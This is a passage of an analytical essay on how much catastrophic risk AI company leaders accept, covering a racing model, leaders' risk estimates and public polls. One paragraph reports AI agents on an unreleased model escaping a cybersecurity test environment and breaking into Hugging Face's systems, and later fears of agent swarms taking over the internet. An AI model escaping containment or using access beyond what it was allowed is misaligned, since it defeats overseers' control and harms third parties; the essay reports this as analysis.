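In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). That promise could take OpenAI out of a race, but only if somebody decides that a rival qualifies, and people who started a company because they distrusted its rivals may never do so.

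The physicist Joseph Rotblat is an older example of someone who changed course. In 1939 he realized that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany might be working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to the British bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues report that he later left the American project after concluding that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. In the terms used here, his *q* had fallen. The head of an AI company is unlikely to make a similar discovery, because the company's rivals are real and publish their results.

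### The pressure of the race

Once several companies are building the technology, competition can make them move fast whatever their leaders are like. Gan's November 2026 model estimates how large that effect could be.

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each spend a fixed 5% of their computing power on safety research and decide how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. More capable AI is more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up each month and reduces the danger. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all three. Each company wants to maximize the expected value of its business and doesn't value risk for its own sake.

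The pace depends on how much safety a company demands in return for a month's delay. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. If one rule set the pace for all three companies, they would accept another month of delay whenever it cut the hazard by at least 0.25%, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A company deciding alone counts the danger to its own business but not to its two rivals' businesses, so it demands a cut three times as large. It demands a further 7.5% because a month's delay reduces its chance of winning the market.

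| What sets the pace | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rule for all three companies | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three separate companies, with no advantage in being early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies racing for the market | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

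The figures in the last row for computing power, months and catastrophe are assumptions, not findings. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability. He then calculated how strongly the market would have to reward speed to make them spend that much. The required reward is not extreme, since a company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win the market 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were level. The model does produce the 69 months, but only if companies almost stop capability research, which real companies are unlikely to accept.

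It is harder to say how much each pressure contributes, because their effects multiply each other. If we remove the advantage of being early, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the risk under the common rule. If we first make each company count the danger to its rivals, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the advantage of being early accounts for only the remaining 39% of the improvement. Averaged over both orders, the advantage of being early explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

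Ordinary risk tolerance is enough to make these companies race, but they give no weight to the public's losses, as people with ordinary concern for others would, even under the common rule. Counting those losses would favor an even slower pace, though counting the public's gains from better AI could favor a faster one.

The model also suggests that a careful newcomer would make the world safer only if it were much safer than its rivals, or made them much safer, because its entry adds competition. If the market's reward for speed stays the same and all the companies are equally careful, two racing companies would take about 28 months and face a 53% risk. A third raises the risk to 75%, and a fourth raises it to 81%.

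### How much of the speed each explanation can carry

Gan chose the market's reward for speed to fit an assumed pace, so the model can't be used to show that competition causes that pace. Optimism about the danger would fit it equally well. In Gan's equations, the hazard a company expects to avoid by waiting a month is proportional to the hazard it believes in. Even with no advantage in being early, companies would therefore race just as fast if they believed the hazard was about an eleventh of its true level (0.75% divided by 8.3%), which means believing the chance of catastrophe is 12% when it is 75%.

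Beliefs could be that far from reality. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% to 10% is below 12%, although the surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed. If the researchers are right, the companies' pace is much less dangerous than Gan's main scenario implies, and their leaders are not misjudging the odds.

An appetite for risk could produce the same speed only if leaders saw the full danger and gave it about an eleventh of its proper weight. The research on founders and chief executives gives no reason to expect so large a difference. The scales in those studies do not translate directly into a weight on catastrophe, but a moderate difference in appetite is more likely to add to the effects of competition than to replace them.

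Competition explains how fast AI companies move better than it explains why people enter the field. In May 2015 Altman had no AI company to protect from rivals, and nothing forced him to start one. His choice depended on believing that AI was coming anyway and that the people he could gather would handle it better than Google would. People who rejected either belief had little reason to join. This selects more clearly for confidence in one's own care and judgment, which may be overconfidence, than for appetite for risk.

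Who leads a company still makes some difference once companies are racing. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies cut its capability research to the level a common rule would set for all three, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. A single very cautious leader could therefore achieve about a quarter of the risk reduction that the rule would, but would probably give up the lead.

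## What the leaders have said and done about catastrophic risk

Some leaders of frontier developers have estimated the probability that AI ends in disaster, and all of them have kept building it. If a chief executive gives an estimate of 25% and keeps building, we can infer that they accept a risk of at least 25% only if they believe that stopping would remove the danger.

The rule for going ahead shows how much depends on this belief. As before, *p* is the perceived risk if the leader goes ahead, and *q* is the risk if the leader stays out. Let *t* be the acceptance threshold that the same leader would have if nobody else were building, which is *B*/(*B* + *L*). With rivals, the leader goes ahead when *p* < *t* + *q*(1 − *t*), so for someone who carries on,

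*t* > (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

Here is what carrying on reveals about a leader who puts the risk at 25%:

| Risk the leader expects after stopping alone | What carrying on reveals about *t* |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | It is above 25% |
| 10% | It is above 16.7% |
| 20% | It is above 6.3% |
| 25% or more | Nothing |

A leader's stated risk estimate is a lower bound on the risk they would tolerate only if the estimate is sincere, it refers to the harm that the decision to continue or stop affects, and the leader thinks that stopping alone would reduce the danger. Most published estimates cover the risk to the whole world from all developers combined, and do not show how that risk would change if one company dropped out.

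### What each leader has said

In September 2025 an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). "Really, really badly" is vaguer than the destruction of humanity, though news reports often list the 25% as his p(doom). The 25% is also probably a rough impression, because the two figures add up to 100% and leave no chance of a mixed outcome.

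"Badly" may cover many different outcomes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a 38-page essay in which Amodei warned of damage to civilization as a whole, and his September 2026 essay lists dangers ranging from loss of control and bioterrorism to serious economic disruption. Anthropic has built some of the most capable models in the world, though Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Since he also believes the world is safer with Anthropic in it, he belongs in the last row of the table, and we can't infer from his 25% how much risk he would accept.

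Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had privately put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 20% (TMZ, *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%*, 2026). Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, gave the same range for Musk and 10% to 25% for Amodei.

Musk's actions are harder to reconcile with these numbers. Fortune (2023) reported that in March 2023 he joined more than 1,000 other people in calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. He founded xAI the same month. In July 2025, after xAI released the model Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that if it didn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", Axios reported.

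A year later *The Economist* asked Musk whether he still saw a 10% to 20% risk that killer robots would end civilization. Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克：别按停止键 享受这段旅程* (2026) reports that he did not deny it, and sums up his advice as not pressing stop and enjoying the ride. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) says Musk accepts a 20% chance of annihilation, but he may accept the estimate without being content to run the risk. By December he was speaking more generally. Vedomosti's *Маск* (2026) reports him saying that there is always some chance that a natural disaster, a world war or AI will bring humanity to the edge of extinction.

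Of these leaders, Musk comes closest to saying he likes the gamble itself. If he values being there to watch, that is part of his *B*, but most of the people who share the risk would not count it as a benefit. However, he has also said that AI was happening anyway, and a person who believes that doesn't need an unusual threshold to carry on.

Altman's statements about the danger have become milder and vaguer. In June 2015 he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, though there would be great companies in the meantime. In May 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When a reporter asked him in July 2026 for the odds that AI wipes out humanity, he called them "very low" and refused to give a number or a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

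Altman told Shontell (2026), in *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, that a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade is unacceptable, and he insisted that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. Leaders rarely discuss how much risk they would accept, as well as how large they think the danger is. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, reported that Altman would accept "bounded risks", such as some hacks and scams, in exchange for the benefits of AI, but not "the really catastrophic risk".

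If we take him at his word, Altman's threshold is below 10%. Outsiders can't check whether he is keeping to it, because "very low" could mean 0.1% or 5%. He also told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is OK. Taken literally, that is a threshold of zero, and someone with that threshold could build AI only if doing so did not increase the risk.

OpenAI's conduct gives some support to Altman's words. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Altman now says that the company should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control it. In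 early September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which in his view poses no existential threat. The two-week pause shows that he will accept a small setback for the sake of safety, but not whether he would accept a large one.

Hassabis also signed the 2023 statement. In a July 2025 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he declined to give a number for the risk because it would suggest more precision than anybody has, but he said the risk was above zero and probably not negligible. According to Axios, Pichai, his boss at Google, told Fridman the same year that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic. Google has kept competing with the other companies. The formula can't be applied here without a number for the risk and a view on what would happen if Google stopped.

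Zuckerberg has mostly denied that there is much to fear. Asked in 2016 whether worries about an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In July 2025 he acknowledged that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, and Meta has spent enormous sums trying to build it. The rule predicts that someone with a very low *p* would go ahead whatever their threshold. Wang, his chief AI officer, sounds more worried, so the two may be going ahead for different reasons.

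There is much less evidence about the leaders of Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely speaks in public. *AI leaders clash over safety fears after Anthropic whistleblower says AI could* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chinese authorities dismissed the Western companies' fears as scaremongering. Executives may be unwilling to contradict their government, so their silence is poor evidence of confidence or boldness.

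### September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, were among 1,171 AI company staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories wrote that every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

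On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had joined Anthropic from OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar said on PBS NewsHour that Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Within months Coxon had concluded that no company could do this work safely.

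Two senior colleagues backed him the same night, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making sure it does what people intend). Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise very capable AI, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

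Among the colleagues he knows, Marks saw the most worry in the most senior people. We would expect the opposite if worried people resigned and confident ones stayed. Promotion may favor people who take the danger seriously, or senior staff may see more alarming evidence. Either way, it is hard to attribute these particular people's behavior to a belief that the danger is small.

On September 9 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee. Axios reported that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without more robust alignment, and that in that case "most people could die".

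Then, on Saturday, September 12, four leaders endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order:

- At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- About an hour later, Musk quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right".
- At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".
- At 7 p.m., Hassabis, whom Berkowitz describes as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

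Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

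Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the worries "made up", according to Martindale. Huang sells chips to the developers but does not build frontier models, so he doesn't decide how carefully anyone tests them, and he earns more when the developers build faster. President Trump also dismissed the worries.

### Slowing together and slowing alone

These leaders supported a joint slowdown on September 12, but that is very weak evidence about their appetite for risk, because bold and cautious people should both want one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, and that a slowdown by every company would cut it to 15% but reduce each leader's gain, *B*, by a tenth. The expected gain would rise from 0.75*B* to 0.765*B* (0.85 × 0.9*B*), so even a leader who cared about a catastrophe only because of the lost profits would vote for the slowdown.

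Slowing down alone is harder to justify. If a leader gives up the same tenth of the benefit but cuts the risk only to 24%, the expected gain falls from 0.75*B* to 0.684*B*. The leader also avoids an expected loss of 0.01*L*, but this makes up for the smaller gain only if *L* is more than 6.6 times *B*. So only leaders with a threshold below about 13% would slow down alone. Leaders who think that slowing alone wouldn't reduce the risk would carry on whatever their threshold.

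The leaders have taken more easy steps than hard ones. The one step Anthropic took alone in September was to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits on speed in Amodei's essay depend on the whole industry. Amodei's reason is that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know the call for a slowdown was a bid for favorable regulation or an election stunt.

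Altman had already hinted at an agreement among the companies, saying that the industry should put egos and competition aside (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He also put off OpenAI's initial public offering until 2027, saying the company had too much safety work to do, and told Shontell that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop development. The delay is a real sacrifice that OpenAI made alone. But a company can postpone an offering without slowing its research, and nobody has yet seen Altman defy his investors over a long pause.

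The case for pushing ahead then depends on how much danger the leaders expect from their rivals, and they may expect too much. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the leaders' *q* is too high. Misjudging rivals in this way would make a cautious person appear to have an appetite for risk.

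### Amodei's answer about the dice

In November, Amodei argued that how companies build AI matters as well as whether they build it, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. He was answering people who object to his position because they picture building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, which he thinks is fundamentally wrong. In his view, the chance that people lose control of a model depends on how carefully a company trains it, how well researchers can see its inner workings, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. The chance that a terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards.

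This does answer a crude version of the charge against him, because someone who puts the risk at 25% and works to reduce it is in a different position from someone who just accepts it. It also explains how an honest person can give a frightening estimate and still want to build AI.

But people's ability to change the risk does not remove it. Amodei's 25% estimate of the chance of disaster already includes a guess about how careful everybody will be, unless he meant the chance if nobody takes any more precautions, and he did not say so. He also gives no figure for the risk if the companies followed his advice, beyond "very small".

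A company also cannot control its rivals' choices. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 23%. If one developer eliminates its own share, the total falls to 19%. If its example also leads the other four to halve theirs, the total falls to 10%. Most of the benefit Amodei hopes for therefore depends on his influence over rivals rather than on the care Anthropic takes with its own models.

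The speed of development is also one of the choices that determine the risk. By Amodei's own argument, a slower pace would make AI safer, so he can't use the dice argument to justify a fast one. He needs the separate argument about China and other competitors to do that.

Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it thought safe AI impossible sets no limit on the risk he would accept, because a leader could put the risk at 5%, 25% or 60% and still believe safe AI is possible. Amodei hasn't said what level of risk would make him stop. Hubinger already thinks Anthropic is not clearly on track to solve the problem of making AI safe.

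### Murati's testimony

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath about how Altman handled a safety review. The court heard her recorded testimony in May 2026, in the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. She also said that by the fall of 2023, when OpenAI's directors briefly dismissed him, Altman was not always candid with her.

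The trial did not settle whether Murati's testimony about safety was accurate. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Murati spoke under oath, which gives her account some weight, but she was describing a private conversation, and she now runs a competing AI company.

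Even if every word is accurate, the account is weak evidence about Altman's tolerance for catastrophic risk. An executive who skips a review may think the model is harmless and the review a formality, or may be in a hurry. If Altman misled Murati, the main problem is candor. That still matters here, because we have less reason to believe his "very low" if he misleads colleagues about safety. Other executives also can't object to a danger if the chief executive tells them that someone has already dealt with it.

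### Are the warnings marketing?

All of this assumes that the leaders mean what they say, which many people doubt. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, at a value that might reach $2 trillion. Many readers thought the post was meant to stir up fear, since people who believe a product could end the world will also believe it is powerful.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies fight regulation by drawing attention to future harms, much as tobacco companies fought it by asking for more research into harms that scientists had already found. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating a law on problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. The letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction followed, though none of the executives who signed the letter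 did what it asked. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the language about extinction and praising voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken much of the law. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably noticed how well the story worked rather than planning it together. The order of events fits his account, but it would also fit if the arguments had persuaded politicians to worry.

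Some leaders have also expressed their fear in private, which counts against the theory that their warnings are marketing. Altman, Musk and their colleagues wrote to one another about the danger in 2015 and 2016, when OpenAI had no product to advertise and no law to weaken. Coxon says that the leaders he knew were more frightened in private than in public. He is only one witness, but he had less to gain than most. Axios' *Scoop* reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares in the company. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would profit if hype raised the value of the whole industry, but he would lose money if his warning led to a ban.

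Fear of AI would help sell Nvidia's chips and Meta's models as much as it helps sell Claude, yet Huang calls the fear made up and Zuckerberg has played it down. The warnings were also risky for a company that wanted light regulation. After Coxon's post, legislators begged House Speaker Mike Johnson to stay in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. However, Berkowitz suggests that by then, showing restraint publicly may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

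Karpf's view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) fits the evidence better than either extreme, at least for Amodei. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, and complains that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. For example, evaluators who work at Anthropic's desks without legal authority could end up as its employees. Karpf also suggests judging Amodei's sincerity by the sale of shares, which he was not worried enough to delay. Anthropic did go ahead in November, with what the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever. Karpf gives Altman less credit for sincerity, although Altman was the one who delayed. But OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic at the time, so it may have had less to lose by waiting.

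The two sides of this dispute imply different values of *p*, and so different appetites for risk. If the warnings are mostly marketing, the leaders privately see less danger than they announce. They are then less willing to gamble with other people's lives than their numbers suggest, though also less honest. If Coxon is right that they soften their fears for the press, they are building despite seeing a higher risk than they admit. Their case for building then depends far more on their belief that the danger would be as great without them.

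## What risk the public would accept

The leaders' appetite for catastrophic risk is unusual only if other people would accept less. Pollsters have asked the public a great deal about AI and disaster, but three questions often get mixed up: how likely people think a catastrophe is, how much it worries them, and how large a chance of it they would accept for AI's benefits. Only the last measures risk tolerance. Someone who puts the chance at 20% may worry less than someone who puts it at 1%, and either might still want the companies to go ahead if AI could cure their sick child.

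### How likely people think it is

Survey answers depend heavily on the response format. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked Americans about the risk of AI causing human extinction in two formats, a few months apart. When people chose from a list of phrases, an estimated 66% thought extinction "not at all likely". In June 2023, 2,407 adults instead gave a percentage chance that it would happen by 2100. The average was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Only about 13% of adults would say exactly zero, so many people who call extinction "not at all likely" would still give it a chance above zero.

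More recent polls mostly use phrases such as "somewhat likely". In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In the same survey, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). At least 24% therefore called both likely, although the two are hard to reconcile. Some people may say "somewhat likely" about anything they can imagine happening.

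A poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 gave a figure half as large, with 27% calling it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Press reports in mid-September, after Coxon's resignation, gave higher figures. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported 63%, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. But a person can see a moderate risk of extinction without thinking extinction likely, so these figures don't show that the share who think it likely rose from 27% to over 60% in a summer.

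### How worried they are

Survey questions about worry combine how likely people think a danger is with how bad they think it would be. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but dreads it could honestly answer either "very concerned" or "not concerned".

In late 2024, 36% of 1,110 American adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI might end the human race, according to MarketingProfs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival in September 2026. The pollsters and the wording differ, but some of the rise is probably real, and it is partly political. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals are concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45% then, 44% now). Both groups have seen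 the same advances in AI, so those advances alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried.

Few people treat the danger as a political priority. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. This does not mean that voters consent to the danger. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up the *Terminator* films in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), said he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

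One of the best recent polls comes from the AP-NORC Center, a polling group in Chicago, which interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of them thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same about promoting innovation.

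In February, before that summer's alarms, 63% already said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). We can't tell from these two polls whether opinion moved, or in which direction. The 63% figure suggests no change, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, and excluding them would raise it to 75%.

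Saying "too fast" also doesn't show how much catastrophic risk a person would accept. Many people who want a slower pace are thinking of their jobs. Both bold and cautious people may want a slowdown, and the same applies to the leaders' call for a joint one.

### The question pollsters have not asked

Pollsters seem never to have asked a representative sample for the highest chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for AI's benefits. A few have asked about cruder trade-offs. Fox News found that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. These answers suggest that most people don't insist on zero risk. But they don't show how much risk people would accept, because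 nobody told the voters how much danger a careful approach would remove or what they would have to give up for it.

*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) comes closer, since its respondents rated how willing they were to accept the risks of an AI system and explained why. But the system was software that handles legal disputes, and respondents rated the severity of its risks at about 3 out of 5, so their answers don't show whether they would accept a risk of extinction.

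Developers haven't found out what risk the public would accept either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety rules 0% for consulting the public or regulators because it found no evidence that the developer had asked people what level of risk they find acceptable.

A survey on acceptable risk would be hard to design. Rethink Priorities warned that people who answer in percentages may not grasp what the percentages imply, so the questions would have to make the difference between 1% and 0.1% vivid. Pollsters could, for example, compare the risk with the chance of dying in a car crash.

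### Researchers expect more good, not less harm

People who work on AI might accept more risk than the public because they expect more benefit from AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4,260 responses to a survey of researchers around the world, conducted in the summer of 2024. It compares some of their answers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics.

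| View | AI researchers | British public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI will not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

The two groups largely agreed on harms. Both most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected much more disagreement.

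The comparison is rough because fewer than 8% of the invited researchers completed the survey, most of them worked in universities, and both surveys predate the advances that frightened people in 2026. But if the pattern also holds for the leaders, they differ from the public mainly in expecting larger gains from AI, so they would accept a higher risk without liking risk any more than the public does.

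Only 3% of researchers in the same survey named existential risk, meaning extinction or something as final, when asked an open question about what worried them most about AI. Yet in a 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5%. Critics dislike the 2023 question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take that survey because he thought many of its questions assumed a doomer's view of AI, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Both results could still be accurate, because a researcher can believe in a 5% chance of catastrophe and worry more about misuse, which is already happening.

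Estimates of the risk depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of about 50% among people who chose to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard, surveyed before it began. That is ten times the researchers' figure on nearly the same question.

### Limits on risks that others impose

Regulators have set limits on acceptable risk from other technologies. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade comes to over 1% a year, at least a hundred times the "unacceptable" threshold for a nuclear plant.

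AI developers seldom state a limit of this kind. They mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. For example, a developer might add protections once a model can help with a biological weapon, without saying how likely an attack would then be.

Regulators' limits are imperfect evidence of what the public wants. The benefits of AI could also justify a higher limit than a nuclear plant's, because AI might cure diseases that nothing else can, whereas other power stations can supply the same electricity. But the benefits would have to be very large to justify a hundredfold difference.

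Psychological research gives another reason to expect a low limit. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the deaths and benefits from various activities. He estimated that, for the same benefit, people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those that others impose on them. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues later asked people about dozens of hazards. People most wanted strict controls on the hazards they dreaded, which were typically ones that they could not control, that might kill many people at once, and that endangered people who gained little from them. They also tended to see more risk in new and poorly understood hazards.

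An AI catastrophe has nearly all of these features for the public, but fewer of them for the head of an AI company, who chose the work, understands the technology and has some control over it. Slovic's findings suggest that many ordinary people would mind the danger less if they had the leaders' jobs. Leaders could therefore mind it less than the public does because of their position, even if they weren't selected for boldness.

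The public's continued use of AI, which some people point to, is little evidence of how much risk they would accept, because nobody makes themselves safer from extinction by giving up a chatbot. This is true even though 85% of the chatbot users in the Yahoo survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

### What ordinary preferences imply

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth if they have the preferences economists usually assume. A journal published the calculation in 2024.

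Economists commonly value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. Running it for one more year adds 10% to consumption in every later year, but also adds a 1% risk of losing each of those years. Since a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, that risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The gain is larger, so people should go ahead. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. When it is worth ten times consumption, the loss equals the 10% gain and they should stop. If the risk were 2% a year, the loss would be 12% from the beginning and they should never start.

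How soon they reach the stopping point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, used earlier to value founders' bets, measures this. If the coefficient is one, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and a person would run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. If the coefficient is two, each doubling adds half as much satisfaction as the one before, and the person would stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance.

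Jones also considered a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently improves life. The highest risk worth taking is then the acceptance threshold:

| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Growth rises and the death rate halves | Unlimited consumption at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
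| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the middle row, for example, the future is worth 325 years of present-day consumption without AI and 342 with faster growth. A 4.9% risk cancels the difference, because 95.1% of 342 is 325. Even unlimited consumption raises the value only to 350, because for a person with this coefficient, more consumption soon adds almost nothing. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100, the future is worth 458 and the person should accept a risk of up to 29%.

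High thresholds can therefore follow from ordinary preferences. A coefficient of one and a coefficient of two are both common assumptions in economics, yet one implies a threshold seven times as high as the other when growth is the only benefit. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) wrote "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" beside the result for a coefficient of one. Jones also said that the people designing AI may not share the average person's risk tolerance, and so may be more willing to gamble, in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*

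Jones notes, however, that richer people should be less willing to gamble because they have less to gain from growth. In his formula, a person with a risk-aversion coefficient of two who consumes 100 times the average should accept a risk of only about 0.05% for faster growth. If AI also halves the death rate, that rises to 25%, because a rich person can enjoy extra years as much as anyone. So a billionaire with ordinary preferences who accepts a large risk is more likely to be doing it for a longer life than for more money. A billionaire might also accept a large risk because of what everyone else would gain.

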